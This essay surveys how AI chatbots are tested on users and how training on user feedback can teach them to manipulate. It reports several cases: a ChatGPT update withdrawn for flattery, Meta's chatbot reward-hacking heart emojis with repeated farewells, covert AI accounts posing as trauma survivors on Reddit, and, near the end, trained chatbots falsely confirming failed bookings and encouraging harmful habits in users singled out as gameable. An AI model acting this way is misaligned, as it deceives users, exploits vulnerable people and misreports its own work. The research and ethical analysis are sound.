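# AI systems that experiment on or manipulate their users: evidence and ethics

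## What does it mean for an AI system to experiment on its users?

Companies that run AI chatbots test them on their users. A company gives some users one version and other users another, records what each group does, and usually keeps the version that scores better. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested a handful of candidate updates this way. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released that version to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

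Search engines, shops and social networks tuned their pages this way long before chatbots. But a chatbot talks to its users, and the company can train it on their reactions, so that it learns to repeat the behavior they responded well to. Researchers want to know whether this teaches chatbots to steer people, and how much chatbots influence what people believe, feel and do. They also disagree about what experiments anyone may run on people who have not agreed to take part.

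"Experiment" has a loose sense and a strict one. Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the word loosely to argue that firms turn whole populations into a laboratory when they release unfinished software and watch what happens. In the strict sense, an experimenter deliberately varies what people get and compares the results. Taylor's complaint about missing safeguards applies to both, but a company learns much less about cause and effect from releasing software to everybody at once, because it has no comparison group.

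### How companies train a chatbot

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that produces text a small piece at a time. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, teaching it to predict what comes next. The model picks up grammar, facts and a range of styles this way, but not yet the manner of an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Developers give the model a prompt, let it write responses, rate them, and adjust the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely.

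The rating serves as a reward signal, and in practice developers combine several such signals. OpenAI assesses whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules for its models, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, and changing the weights changes the chatbot's character.

User feedback is one possible source of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists its forms: a thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. The older practice is to have annotators compare answers under written guidelines. Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, object that annotators do not share the public's goals and tastes. That objection is reasonable, but annotators are at least instructed to judge quality, and a user who returns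 the next day is not judging the quality of the answers by doing so.

Meta used the heart emoji that users can attach to messages from its chatbot, Meta AI, as a training signal. Users left a heart on about 0.1% of messages. The team built a reward model from a million examples of real traffic. This second program estimates how likely a response is to receive a heart. They then trained the chatbot on a mixture of three scores, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The reward model was known to give low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely reward a refusal, and to be poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

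### Trials, A/B tests and bandits

Part of the case for hearts was their correlation with continued use. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot may well both give more hearts and keep using it, so hearts may not be the cause. OpenAI gives the same warning about its research on emotional use of ChatGPT, which found that longer daily use correlated with worse outcomes. It says that records of ordinary use show how people behave, but that isolating a cause takes a controlled study.

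The standard controlled study is the randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* explains that random assignment balances everything else that could affect the outcome, so only the treatment and random noise can account for a difference between the groups. An A/B test is such a trial on a live product. *Engineering for a Science-Centric Experimentation Platform* (2019) describes it as the most common kind of online experiment. The participants are whoever logs in, and the software records the outcome without asking them anything.

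Meta's test compared a model with no training on hearts, one with a little and one with more. The team assigned users at random and collected at least a million prompts for each model. At the baseline rate, a million responses receive about 1,000 hearts. The model with a little training on hearts received 9.7% more, or about 1,097 per million, and the one with more training received 28% more, or about 1,280. With a million responses per model, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two models by about 46 hearts, so the first gain is about twice that size and the second about six times.

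Those calculations treat every prompt as independent, but the team randomised people, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The smaller gain is therefore less certain than it looks, though the larger one is probably reliable. The heavily trained model that produced the larger gain also had a 16% drop in its helpfulness score. It said goodbye more often, sometimes turn after turn, because users tend to leave hearts on farewells. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Engineers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score in a way its designers did not want.

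Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022) report in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* that technology companies routinely run hundreds if not thousands of tests at once, each with millions of users. The paper also requires assignments to be independent across tests, so one person can be in many tests at the same time.

A bandit algorithm adjusts the split between versions as results come in, rather than fixing it in advance. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to spend some coins finding out which pays best, but wants to spend the rest on that machine. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* calls these two aims exploration and exploitation, and treats a fixed trial as the extreme case that only explores. Suppose 10,000 users each see one of two greetings. A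 fixed trial with an even split shows 5,000 of them the worse greeting, even if the other does better from early on, whereas a bandit shows most users the better one as evidence accumulates. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the field back to 1933.

According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), bandit algorithms began as a design for medical trials that would yield useful data while harming fewer patients, and companies now use them to choose content, tune websites and place advertisements. In a trial where the reward is recovery, patients benefit from being shifted towards the treatment with the best results, but when the reward is time spent in an app, the same procedure efficiently moves users towards whatever keeps them there longest.

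### Who runs the experiment

Usually, the company that owns the product runs the experiment. Its staff choose the versions, and software randomly assigns users to them. The product team knows what is being tested, but users generally don't. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, describe how companies treat accepting the terms of service as consent, although most people never read them. They worry most about changes to a page's underlying algorithm, because users can't see these as they might see a new button. A new version of a chatbot is this kind of change.

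Research institutions must submit studies on people to an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board). Companies have no such duty for A/B tests, and Polonioli and colleagues find that these tests rarely undergo an ethics review. OpenAI runs safety checks before it tries a model on a small number of users. At the time of the 2025 update, the checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In its account of the process, the company doesn't mention any review of the test itself as research on people.

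Outside researchers work under different rules. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) sets out the academic norm that participants should give informed consent, which includes knowing that they will be talking to a language model, what the risks are and what happens to their data. A team that wants to hide the model needs explicit approval from an ethics committee. Hiding it can serve a scientific purpose, because people who know they are talking to an AI may react to that fact more than to the conversation.

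Researchers from the University of Zurich ran a covert experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For months, the researchers posted AI-written comments to see whether they changed minds. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. The researchers chose the treatment and said that a university ethics committee had approved the work. The users they argued with did not know about the experiment, and the forum's moderators complained to the university and made the study public. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, suggests that individual consent may be too narrow a test, because a covert study can also harm a community and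 break its shared rules.

The third experimenter is the system. Engineers set the options and the score, then a bandit algorithm or something similar decides which user gets which option. The engineers know the rule and can check the record afterwards, but no person chooses the version each user gets. An ethics board would have trouble with such a study because it would have to approve letting a program plan the experiment. *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), a Microsoft research project page on such systems, criticized how little debate there was about them, even among scientists. Bird, Barocas and colleagues wrote in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that companies were already trying the techniques on a massive scale.

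An AI system becomes an experimenter when it chooses what to try on live users based on what worked before. Training a chatbot on user feedback is not enough by itself. At Meta, people chose the three versions, and users were assigned to them at random. The reinforcement learning took place offline, with predicted heart reactions as the reward.

### Experimenting and manipulating

Four words for what a chatbot may do to people need rough definitions.

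- Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.
- Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means.
- Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or getting round a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.
- Engagement is how much people use a product, for example how long a session lasts or how often they return.

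An experiment is a way of finding something out, while manipulation is a way of influencing someone, and either can occur without the other. For example, Google's comparison of shades of blue for advertising links, which Polonioli and colleagues cite as a classic A/B test, did not bypass anyone's judgement. Chatbots undergo similar tests. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats* collects posts from users who seem to have received different layouts of search results in ChatGPT, although its writer could not reproduce them. In the table below, the two examples without an experiment are invented.

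| | Leaves judgement alone | Exploits or gets round judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment** | Google compares shades of blue on advertising links | AI accounts on r/changemyview pose as people with painful histories while researchers measure whether minds change |
| **No experiment** | A chatbot gives every user the same plain answer about train times | A companion chatbot pleads loneliness whenever a user says goodnight, on an instruction its maker applies to everyone |

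The remedies differ too. Consent forms and ethics boards cover the cases in the top row but not the lonely companion, which would fall under a ban on manipulation. Such a ban would still allow secret tests of colours. Whether those tests need permission is a separate question. *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* counts even technical tests, such as slowing a page down to see how people respond, as experiments on humans, because they systematically vary what people experience.

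Experiments can also lead a company to manipulate users without anyone planning it. A test that counts only clicks or return visits doesn't distinguish a version that helped people from one that tricked them. Polonioli and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that many of today's dark patterns, interface designs that exploit users' biases, were adopted because they did well in A/B tests. Meta's chatbot is a less clear case. Training on hearts made it more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users presumably just enjoyed the warmth, but a count of hearts doesn't measure whether it was good for them.

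### Why a conversation differs from a news feed

In the best-known experiment on a feed, Facebook showed some people fewer positive or fewer negative posts for a week and then counted the emotional words in their own posts. Polonioli and colleagues report that the effects were tiny, with people who saw fewer positive posts using 0.1% fewer positive words. Facebook could only filter and reorder what other people had written, whereas a chatbot writes its own message to one reader in response to what that reader has just told it.

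A chatbot may also remember earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. The Zurich team had to use a second model to guess each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. Many users give a chatbot such information unprompted, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

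This makes the treatment in a chatbot experiment hard to specify. Unlike a shade of blue, which is the same for everyone who sees it, each version of a chatbot produces different text for every user, and no one can read it all beforehand. Han and colleagues worked out what their training had done by reading samples and running a program that rates the mood of a text, but they admit that this approach does not scale and misses finer changes. A chatbot can also adjust within a single exchange. If reassurance doesn't work, it can try a joke in the next message and continue with whichever works, and this would not appear in the company's list of A/B tests.

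## When does influencing someone become manipulating them?

Manipulation is usually contrasted with both rational persuasion and coercion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates the contrast with a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. If she argues that summer shoppers stay out longer, or offers overtime pay, she is using rational persuasion, because she gives them reasons openly and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option, though they still understand their situation and choose that option themselves. But if she makes that threat without the power to fire anyone, she is manipulating them, because they are acting on a false belief that she gave them.

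Deception is easy to classify as manipulation. Flattery, guilt trips and cleverly chosen facts are harder to classify, and chatbots can produce all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds that some familiar tactics are hard to cover under each.

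### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decisions. The manipulator changes what a person believes, wants, feels or does without the person knowing, or in a way that defeats assumptions people can normally rely on.

Susser and colleagues compare two groups of friends trying to influence someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. One group puts fine martinis in front of her. She can see the temptation, so whatever she decides is her own decision. The other group knows that she worries about her weight and posts articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. The articles are accurate, and she stays sober, as she thinks she should. Susser and colleagues still say that these friends manipulated her, because they steered her decision without her knowing it. On this view, influence can be manipulative even when the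 message is true and the result is good.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, gives a shorter definition, which adds that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. In the longer article, the only strict requirement is that the influence be hidden. Exploiting a weakness is the usual method, and close targeting makes it more effective.

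The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because people never know everything about what influences them. Few smokers could explain the psychology behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers need only a roughly correct idea of why the warning is there. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print it, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, that idea would be wrong and smokers could fairly complain of manipulation. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user needs to know roughly what the chatbot's pleas and compliments are for, but doesn't need to understand neural networks.

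Open guilt trips are the hardest cases for the account. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. Barnhill calls this manipulation. Susser and colleagues disagree because the daughter knows what he is doing. In their view, either she could have resisted and gave in to a bad reason, or she could not have resisted and he coerced her.

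Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, finds it implausible that manipulation must be hidden. He gives the example of a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it succeeds in staying hidden. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would then stop being a manipulator the moment the buyer saw through him. Klenk argues that this makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the salesman. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, since they also speak of "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The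 salesman's technique could qualify as one even when it fails.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from these settings, whether or not the attempt is secret. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true, and she attends to the ones that matter to the decision at hand. Her desires follow what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions fit the facts and draw her attention to what is important.

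In one of his examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, and she wants Lebanese food. Hansel, who wants Chinese, sulks. Gretel already knew his preference, so he has told her nothing new and concealed nothing. He is trying to make his wishes weigh more with her than they should on her turn. In another example, Jack and his partner are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays when he reminds her of possible layoffs at her firm. The layoffs are a real worry, but he brings them up because she is easier to bully when she is anxious.

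Noggle judges the ideal settings by what the influencer believes, just as we call people liars for saying what they think is false, even if it turns out to be true. So describing starving children vividly to make a listener give their suffering its proper weight is not manipulation, even though it works through feeling. Noggle accepts the awkward result that a sincere racist who stirs up fear does not manipulate anyone, because he thinks the fear is justified. The racist commits a different wrong, which may be worse than manipulation.

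Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for this account because the person who gives in may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Noggle revised his account in 2025 to argue that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The encyclopedia leaves open whether pressure works that way.

### Indifference to reasons

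By Klenk's own definition, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. They would have used the method even if it revealed no reasons. Parents who get a small child into a coat by making it a race may have excellent reasons for wanting the coat on, but the race doesn't show the child any of them. Klenk would call that manipulation, though he suspects such manipulation is often permissible.

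He first called the manipulator's attitude "carelessness". In a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

This definition fits software unusually well, because a program that picks messages by how many users return the next day gives no weight to whether a message helped anyone understand anything. But the definition also covers much harmless behaviour, including some cheerfulness and small talk, so it cannot be used as a list of things to ban.

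### Four features to look for in an AI system

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on, without settling on a definition themselves. They also ask how each feature could be detected in an AI system.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can check for this with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to link the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. The incentive exists if a path runs from a decision to the reward through the user's state of mind. Suppose a program recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. If it maximises only the next click, it gains nothing by changing what the user will want tomorrow. If it maximises the sum of all future clicks, it gains by making the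 user's future tastes easier to satisfy. The diagram does not show whether the system has learned to exploit the path, and nobody had applied the method to language models when Carroll and colleagues wrote. The analysis also has to cover the training data, because a model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and internet posts.

**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Under one proposed test, a system intended its influence if it had alternatives and estimated that none would serve its objective better. This is hard to check in a language model because its estimates are hidden in its internal workings. Another test is to change the circumstances. If pleading stops keeping users in the conversation and the system switches to jokes, then to cliffhangers, always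 choosing whatever keeps them there, it appears to be pursuing that influence. Pleading that continued regardless would look more like a verbal habit.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask users, but users may be wrong, and a question such as "did it try to influence you?" encourages them to say yes. Researchers can instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire in some cases.

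On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. A randomised controlled trial can estimate that difference, but it is hard to choose what to compare the action with. A chatbot might do less good than a friend but more than an evening alone. Someone also has to decide which changes make a person worse off, and any answer will be contested when the changes are to political opinions.

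### The accounts applied to four cases

In the first of four imagined conversations, a user shows a chatbot a business plan with no realistic source of income, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. In the second, a user says goodnight, and a companion chatbot replies that it will be sad and alone. In the third, a user says that he wants to die, and the chatbot begs him to ring a crisis line, for his sister's sake as well as his own. In the fourth, a chatbot recommends saving for a pension. It has worked out that the user is anxious, so it picks the true arguments most likely to persuade an anxious person. In these examples, the praise and the goodnight plea come from training that favoured whatever pleased users or kept them talking.

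| | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk | Features from Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Praise for a weak plan** | Manipulation if the user takes it for an honest opinion | Manipulation if the system's own assessment is that the plan is weak | Manipulation | Incentive and covertness; harm if the user invests |
| **Guilt at goodbye** | Manipulation only if the purpose is hidden | Manipulation, because the guilt is unwarranted | Manipulation | Incentive; covertness and harm vary by user |
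| **Plea to ring a crisis line** | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, because the alarm fits the danger | Depends on why the system pleads | Possibly intent; little covertness; likely benefit |
| **Arguments fitted to personality** | Manipulation if the fitting is hidden | Not manipulation if the arguments are relevant and nothing important is missing | Depends on whether the fitting aims to explain or only to work | Covertness; harm unclear |

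The accounts disagree most about the goodnight plea. If the user falsely believes that the chatbot is lonely, the plea is deceptive, and Susser and colleagues would condemn it too. The disagreement is about a user who knows the line is there to keep her talking but feels guilty anyway and stays another half hour. On Susser and colleagues' account, she has merely acted on a bad reason. Noggle and Klenk are more convincing here, because the plea still worked on her even though she knew its purpose.

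The crisis plea shows a drawback of Klenk's broad definition. If the system pleads because pleading gets people to ring, and would plead whether or not the plea gave them a reason to, it manipulates them on his definition. Klenk can still say that the system does nothing wrong, but a developer who banned manipulation as he defines it would need an exception for such cases. In practice, a good plea would often be allowed without the exception, because the sister's grief is a reason to ring.

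Whether the chatbot's advice about the pension is manipulative depends largely on what it leaves out. A good teacher also chooses examples to suit the pupil, but Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant facts as manipulation, as when a charity collector doesn't mention how much of the money goes on salaries. By that standard, a chatbot that gave the anxious user every frightening statistic about old age but kept quiet about the fees would be manipulating him, even if everything it said was true. Susser and colleagues would object even to a complete set of arguments if the user didn't know that the chatbot was fitting them to his anxiety.

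### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Noggle defines manipulation by the intention behind it, and Susser and colleagues hold that the influence must be hidden on purpose. Many people doubt that a language model intends anything. If they are right, and the model's makers did not plan its guilt trips either, then under both definitions nobody seems to have manipulated the user.

Carroll and colleagues define intent without making any claim about a mind. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if the behaviour belongs to a systematic pattern that serves an objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts the same definition, and both papers use it to separate systematic manipulation from accidents. If training repeatedly adjusted a chatbot towards farewells that kept people talking, its guilt trips would not be accidents, because their effect on users would explain why it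 produces them. Carroll and colleagues would hesitate to call it manipulation if a system tried such a line once, at random, while exploring, even if the line were covert, harmful and rewarded.

This reply is good enough for most practical purposes, but what training rewarded explains only how a habit arose, not whether the system plans anything when it speaks. Meta's chatbot, trained on heart emojis, said "bye" more often because users reward farewells, and it would be odd to say that it schemed to collect hearts. The test of changing the circumstances addresses planning more directly. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* offers a looser category, non-accidental influence, which can include recommendation programs and generative AI without attributing intentions to them.

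People sometimes give an AI system an objective and leave it to find the means. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. The people who set such an objective have a weak excuse if they say they never chose the tactics. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, however unpredictable the systems become.

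### If all communication influences people

Another objection is that this reasoning would make every answer manipulative, since every answer influences its reader and a chatbot has to use some tone and put some fact first. A surgeon faces the same problem. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, though the figures mean the same thing, and she has to begin with one of them.

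Some researchers count all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues think this definition is too broad. A program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help pupils learn faster is useful only if it changes what they believe, and pupils can ask for that change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia answers the objection that some influence is unavoidable with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones, on his way to a job interview, takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him for pushing his rival out. Similarly, a chatbot has to say something when a user leaves, but that does not excuse a developer who selects the farewell that makes leaving hardest.

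There may still be no sharp boundary. According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats manipulation as a matter of degree. How manipulative an influence is depends on how closely it resembles the clear cases, in features such as whether it exploits weaknesses, lacks transparency or has effects the person does not want. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence provoked the complaint, and whether that kind of influence is a problem. Anyone who writes rules for a chatbot has to ask similar questions.

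### What developers tell their models not to do

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its chatbot Claude should behave. It bars Claude from exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, Anthropic writes, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution also rules out flattery and discourages Claude from encouraging reliance that is not in the user's real interest. Businesses that build products on Claude may not make it use false urgency or threats against their users.

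These rules draw on several accounts. The ban on exploiting weaknesses resembles the shorter definition by Susser and colleagues, while "accurate and relevant" is close to Noggle's standard for emotions. The crisis plea passes, but the goodnight plea fails unless the loneliness is real and is a good reason to stay. Fitting arguments to an anxious user passes the disclosure test if Claude could comfortably say, "I chose these because you seem worried about money."

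The disclosure test would not be enough by itself. Klenk, like Susser and colleagues, discusses an employee who tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink so that he can win a promotion over her. He is open about his aim, so the test would not stop him. The test also relies on the model's judgment of what it could comfortably reveal. If training has distorted that judgment, the model may judge that it has nothing to hide, much as Noggle's sincere racist sees nothing wrong with the fear he spreads.

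OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, start from the goal of the influence. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and its examples include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and stressing some viewpoints while omitting others. This rule would cover the pension advice if the chatbot kept quiet about fees to serve such an agenda. Flattery often serves no identifiable agenda, and OpenAI deals with it in a separate rule, which says that the model should help users rather than simply praise or agree with them, and that its factual answers should not change with a question's phrasing. OpenAI had already published a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, about two months before it released the update it had to withdraw for flattering people.

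## Why would a chatbot learn to steer the people it talks to?

Training can reward flattery even when a company has a written rule against it, as OpenAI does. For the update it withdrew in 2025, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. When the reward depends on how users react, anything that changes their reaction can raise it.

### A reward that depends on the user's state of mind

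When a chatbot's score comes from the user, a reply can score well because it was good, or because it left the user in a state of mind to approve of it. For a single reply, training tries to raise this quantity:

E[ R(a, θ′) ], where θ′ = f(θ, a)

Here *a* is the reply and θ is the user's state before reading it, including mood, beliefs and knowledge. The function *f* describes how the reply changes that state into θ′, and R is the reward the user then gives. E means the average over all users and conversations.

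The reply appears twice in the formula because the user judges it and it can also change how she judges. Suppose a user asks for a train ticket and the booking fails. The chatbot can win her approval by finding another train, or by letting her believe that she has a ticket. Unless something else in the reward penalises the lie, training favours whichever reply gets more approval.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this problem in programs that recommend news. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which here are the readers. A program scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with unusual tastes.

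An incentive can exist without a program acting on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior "present" if the behavior would raise the program's score, "revealed" if the program would learn the behavior given enough training, and "pursued" if the program actually behaves that way.

Krueger and colleagues found that, in very simple test problems, basic learning programs usually did not act on the incentive to change their own inputs, as the researchers wanted. Many did act on it when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection can favour a learner whose actions improve its results later, even if the learner does not plan ahead. A company that tries several chatbots and keeps the one with the most returning users is selecting in much the same way.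 Moving learners between environments, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused, removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the researchers' simulated news service.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the user's state into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The usual theory assumes one fixed reward function. They allow a different one, R_θ, for each state of mind θ, so the same person may judge the same event differently at different times. A recommendation program that adds up clicks as they happen is then maximising

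R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …

where each term is the judgement of the person as they are at that step, after everything the program has already done to them.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a program can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the program scores −100 for the first exposure. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the program scores +100 for each later one. If the program plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is always to show him the theories. The researchers also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the program could ever get from the unchanged one, a program that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing them.

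Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so a program that ignores later effects will favor it. Chatbots are often trained on ratings given after the answer is finished, which Carroll and colleagues compare to letting the person as they are at the end judge everything that came before. If the answer has flattered or misled that person, the rating won't reflect any objections they would have had at the start.

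"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's judgements should count, such as their first, their last, or the one they would have reached without the AI. Each rule either left some incentive for unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

### An example with invented numbers

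Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are gameable, meaning that harmful replies can win their approval. Each user describes a bad plan, such as stopping a medicine without asking a doctor, and the chatbot can either validate the plan or be honest about it. Gameable users approve of validation 90% of the time and of honesty 30% of the time. Other users approve of validation 10% of the time and of honesty 70%. These figures are invented.

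| What the chatbot does | Approvals from the 20 | Approvals from the 980 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 6 | 686 | 0.692 |
| Always validates | 18 | 98 | 0.116 |
| Validates only gameable users | 18 | 686 | 0.704 |

Flattering everyone would lower the score sharply, so training would quickly discourage it. The highest-scoring policy is to be honest with 98% of users and validate the gameable 2%. It scores only 0.012 higher than complete honesty, so a company watching the average would see a slight improvement even though every gameable user now gets the harmful reply.

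The chatbot also has to tell the two groups apart. With these numbers, validating a user is the better strategy only if that user is more than 50% likely to be gameable. A random user has a 2% chance of being gameable, or odds of 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. A single message will rarely contain such a clue, but a long conversation or a stored profile might.

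### What Williams and colleagues tried in 2024

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would find such strategies through training. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play the users.

In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations with simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on both with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from answers individually marked good or bad. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

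There were four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft, and likes encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, room, table or event ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To hide the failure |
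| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Asks a question that gives away a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, the chatbot behaved acceptably almost everywhere, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with three versions of Google's Gemma-2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

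In the booking setting, users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. A false confirmation would fool almost anyone, however sensible, because users cannot see what the tool did.

### Personalisation and targeting

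It is much less plausible in the therapy setting that everyone would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others who approved of good advice. The chatbot saw notes, like those a memory feature might store, on each user's age, job, history and character. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

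Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving other users appropriate advice. It treated gameable users about as badly when they were rare as when they were common. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris.

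The word "gullible" might have made it obvious whom to target, so the researchers ran further tests in which half the users were gameable. In one, the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suspect that a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. A chatbot can therefore pick its targets using any detail that correlates with favourable reactions, including one that doesn't describe a weakness and that a reviewer might see nothing wrong with.

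In another test, the chatbot had no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so it had to infer from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It made many mistakes, but it still often targeted gameable users without a stored profile.

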